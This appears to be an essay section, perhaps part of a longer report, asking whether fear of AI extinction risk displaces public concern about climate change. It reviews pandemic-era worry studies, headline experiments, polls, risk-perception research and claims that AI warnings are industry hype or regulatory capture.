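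COVID-19 allowed a much harder test, because it frightened nearly everyone within weeks for reasons unrelated to the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, questioned the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change detectably. The average answer to the fourth, which concerned the respondent's own family, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% said the opposite. They were almost evenly divided about which was the bigger threat to the United Kingdom.

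The topics people discussed did change. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. Tweets about COVID made up only 1.5% of the total. If people had posted these in addition to their usual tweets, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143%, so the extra tweets explain almost none of the drop.

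Weber herself worked on another test, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. An early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism. The team concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

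The British result is less conclusive than it looks. A third of the original respondents did not return for the second survey. Youth climate strikes and Australian wildfires were in the news between the two surveys and may have raised concern that the pandemic then lowered. The surveys also measured beliefs about climate change more than feelings about it. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, calls the evidence mixed and cites studies in which climate worry did fall during the pandemic or a war. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, in which fear of one risk makes people more alert to others.

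Still, a lockdown intrudes on daily life far more than a forecast about superintelligence does. If the pandemic hardly reduced concern about the climate in Britain, headlines about AI probably won't reduce it much either. Stokes's complaint was about attention, and it has better support than the claim that people have stopped caring.

### Experiments with headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes the largest experiments on AI and distraction. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three online studies between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten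 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, did not fall, and in the first study they rose by 0.18. In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not recur in the larger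 third study. All groups considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

Hoes concluded, in a press release from the University of Zurich, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, advising readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. These experiments can't support that advice. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas critics complain about months of coverage. Rating scales also let people increase every worry at the same time, but budgets and parliamentary time are limited. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

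There appears to be no published experiment on whether warnings about AI make people worry less about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked how important people found other issues in society, but their article does not report the answers. An experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show a random half of their participants articles about extinction through AI, then ask everyone about warming and have them divide a sum of money between the two problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, the largest change Evensen's team saw, they would need about 2,000 people in each group.

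### Money and political time

Private donors have given too little to AI safety to have reduced climate funding much, even if every dollar had come from a climate charity. Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risks up to the end of 2021 equal 1% to 2% of what donors gave for cutting emissions in 2023 alone. AI safety has grown since then, and a single large donor who switched could matter to a small organisation, but nobody seems to have traced grants from one cause to the other.

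Public spending depends partly on public concern. *Credible Threat*, a survey study of attitudes to coronavirus and climate change, found that people who saw a greater threat were more willing for the government to fund research on reducing it, even after controlling for political views. So if fear of AI doesn't reduce concern about climate change, support for climate spending may not fall either. However, the survey finding is a correlation, and finance ministers also respond to debt and lobbying.

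AI and climate change would most plausibly compete for political time, because a legislature has a fixed number of days. But climate change already has stronger competitors than AI. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked adults in June about important issues facing the country, 88% named the cost of living, 78% the health service and 53% climate change and the environment (ONS, 2026). Crime, immigration and employment also ranked above climate change, and AI was not among the commonly reported issues that ONS named. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that people's main national concerns across 107 countries are the economy, work, governance and safety.

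No published data series appears to compare how much news coverage or parliamentary time the two threats receive. Even if AI coverage had risen while climate coverage fell, the cause would be unclear, because news about wars and prices could also displace climate coverage. The pandemic was easier to study because it began on a known date and affected everyone.

AI and climate change can also draw attention to each other. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fear of AI harming the environment was among the 20 or so most common fears in a 2026 American survey, and that opposition to data centres has since hardened in both parties. Someone opposing a data centre at a meeting may be worried about the climate, the electricity bill or AI itself.

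### What the polls ask

That survey is also the clearest recent case of pollsters asking the same people about both threats. Every year, Chapman University in California asks Americans how afraid they are of many things, and counts those who answer "afraid" or "very afraid". In April 2026 it surveyed 1,221 adults, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report. AI "harming the political process" ranked third at 51.9%, and AI "hurting the economy" seventh at 49.7%. Climate change ranked below both, but just above AI replacing people at work.

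These ranks depend heavily on what Chapman put on the list. AI entered the top ten for the first time partly because the university had added new questions about it. The items that reached the top ten also concern politics and the economy. They don't show that Americans are more afraid of extinction through AI than of climate change, or that they fear extinction at all. The margin of error is 3.79 percentage points, so the order of the third to tenth fears is uncertain, as Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* notes.

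Chapman University's earlier surveys allow a rough check on the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. The share of Americans who feared AI replacing people in the workforce rose from 46.8% in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) to 49.2% in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), while the share who feared "climate change impacting where I live" rose from 38.4% to 41.5%. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two, one fear should have fallen. But these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and both fears could have grown at the expense of a third. The wording of the climate question also makes fear of AI look larger by comparison, because someone can be afraid for the planet without expecting much harm at home.

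Polls about the survival of humanity usually ask only about AI. Days after the resignation at Anthropic in September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total is 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes as about two-thirds. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI. "Concerned" can mean anything from slight worry to dread, and without the same question about climate change, neither figure shows which threat people consider greater.

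The period a question covers also matters. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that a Public First poll asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about the next five years, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026) says the World Risk Poll asks about the threat from climate change over the next 20 years, and asks about no other risk this way. A respondent who expects AI to change everything by 2030 and the worst heat to arrive in 2045 could truthfully rank AI first in the first poll and climate change first in the second.

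Telling a pollster that AI might destroy humanity is also very different from acting on that belief. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people resist thinking about their own deaths and are poor at imagining exponential growth. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports that their team tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most. A message that mobilises so few people is unlikely to draw many away from the climate movement. The test predates the Hugging Face breach and the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed how people respond.

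### Why a new danger alarms people more than a familiar one

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why the public's fears differ from experts' estimates. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described two sets of qualities that make a hazard frightening. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and capable of killing many at once. They are also uneasy about hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power has most of these qualities. Two of the lay groups he discussed ranked it as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

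James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, explained the alarm about AI in similar terms in September 2026. He told Broad and Metz that people "tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones", and that they think flying is more dangerous than driving although it is safer. He said people neither understand AI nor feel in control of it. His comparison is fair as psychology, but it doesn't show that the fear of AI is excessive. Analysts know that flying is safer from counts of deaths, and there are no such counts for a technology that does not exist yet. People may also have good reason to be more careful with something they don't understand.

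Climate change is frightening in some of the same ways, but it arrives slowly, and people get used to it. Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than 2 billion American social media posts in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies* (2019). They estimated that people judge whether the weather is unusual by comparing it with roughly the past two to eight years. If the planet warms by 0.25 degrees a decade and people compare today with five years ago, a typical year feels only about 0.12 degrees warmer than normal, even though the total warming is about 1.4 degrees. Moore's team also found that people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures but remained just as unhappy in them, so attention changed more than feeling, as it had in the pandemic.

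Disasters interrupt this habituation. The World Risk Poll has found that people's opinions on climate change reflect their experience of severe weather as well as scientific evidence. People may also get used to AI. In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Using AI may make people less afraid of it, or people who already fear it may avoid using it.

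The novelty of AI and the slowness of warming affect how much attention each threat gets, but they have no bearing on how many people either will kill. Public alarm is therefore a poor guide to the size of a risk, and attention to the two threats would differ even if nobody were promoting one of them.

### The charge of hype

Several critics think that somebody is distracting the public. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on the public. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can comprehend, and that a technology that might destroy the world is the most flattering creation of all. He thinks people should reject this framing rather than argue about probabilities.

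Richard Seymour, a writer on the radical left, calls the inflated threat a form of corporate hype. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes him as saying that attributing human powers to machines hides the fact that their purposes are human. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For instance, if compulsory safety tests cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford them, but a start-up with $20 million would have to close.

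These critics describe different benefits. Hype is supposed to attract customers and investors by making the product seem powerful, while regulatory capture is supposed to produce rules that keep competitors out. A company could want both, but would get neither if fear led a government to ban its best product. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that extinction talk caused the boom in AI investment. They suggest more simply that ChatGPT made people interested in AI, which led to both the investment and the fear. They add that OpenAI's agreements with its staff restricted discussion of all harms, which would be an odd choice for a company trying to publicise one of them.

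The fear also predates the companies. I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded. People with nothing to sell share the fear. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, as Ball himself mentions, and Russell and Bengio work at universities. The fear's age does not make it correct, however. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when much of this thinking developed there, told Broad and Metz that too many people now interpret every event in light of a story they have told for more than a decade.

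Independent experts also disagree widely. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he worried far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study in which 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most over five years. No more than 27% chose any one area. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the concentration of power and disinformation, while dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. So the fear of extinction extends well beyond the companies, but it is not the field's main concern.

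Defenders of the companies also reply that no sensible business would invite regulation of its own product. This does not answer Sacks, who says that Anthropic wants regulation. A better test is which rules a company supports. Licensing requirements would mostly burden newcomers, and a pause for everyone might preserve the current leaders' advantage. Strict liability for accidents, or the nationalisation that The Nation proposes, would cost the leaders most, so a company that campaigned for those measures would be hard to accuse of regulatory capture.

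Motives cannot settle whether the warning is true, but they do affect how strongly it counts as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. If a company would issue warnings with 90% probability when the danger was real and 60% when it was not, hearing one should raise that estimate only to about 14%. If an independent researcher would warn with 90% and 30% probability, it should rise to 25%. These figures are invented, but they show that an interested party's warning is weak evidence rather than none. Reassurance from interested parties should be treated with the same caution, and Sacks's profession gives him reasons to prefer light regulation.

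The same test applies to climate change, where oil companies gain from doubt about warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined forecasts that Exxon's own scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and found that 63% to 83% of them accurately predicted the warming that followed. But the company's public statements stressed how uncertain the science was. Anyone who dismissed everything from Exxon because of its interests would have rejected accurate forecasts along with the misleading statements.

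Other people also gain from alarm. When voters are worried about the climate, solar manufacturers sell more panels, environmental charities raise more money, and researchers may find it easier to get grants. These interests are a reason to check their claims, and anyone can check the warming itself against published measurements. A claim that warming will end civilisation is harder to check, so the speaker's interests deserve more weight in judging it. Interests deserve even more weight in the case of AI, because outsiders can seldom check what the companies tell the public.
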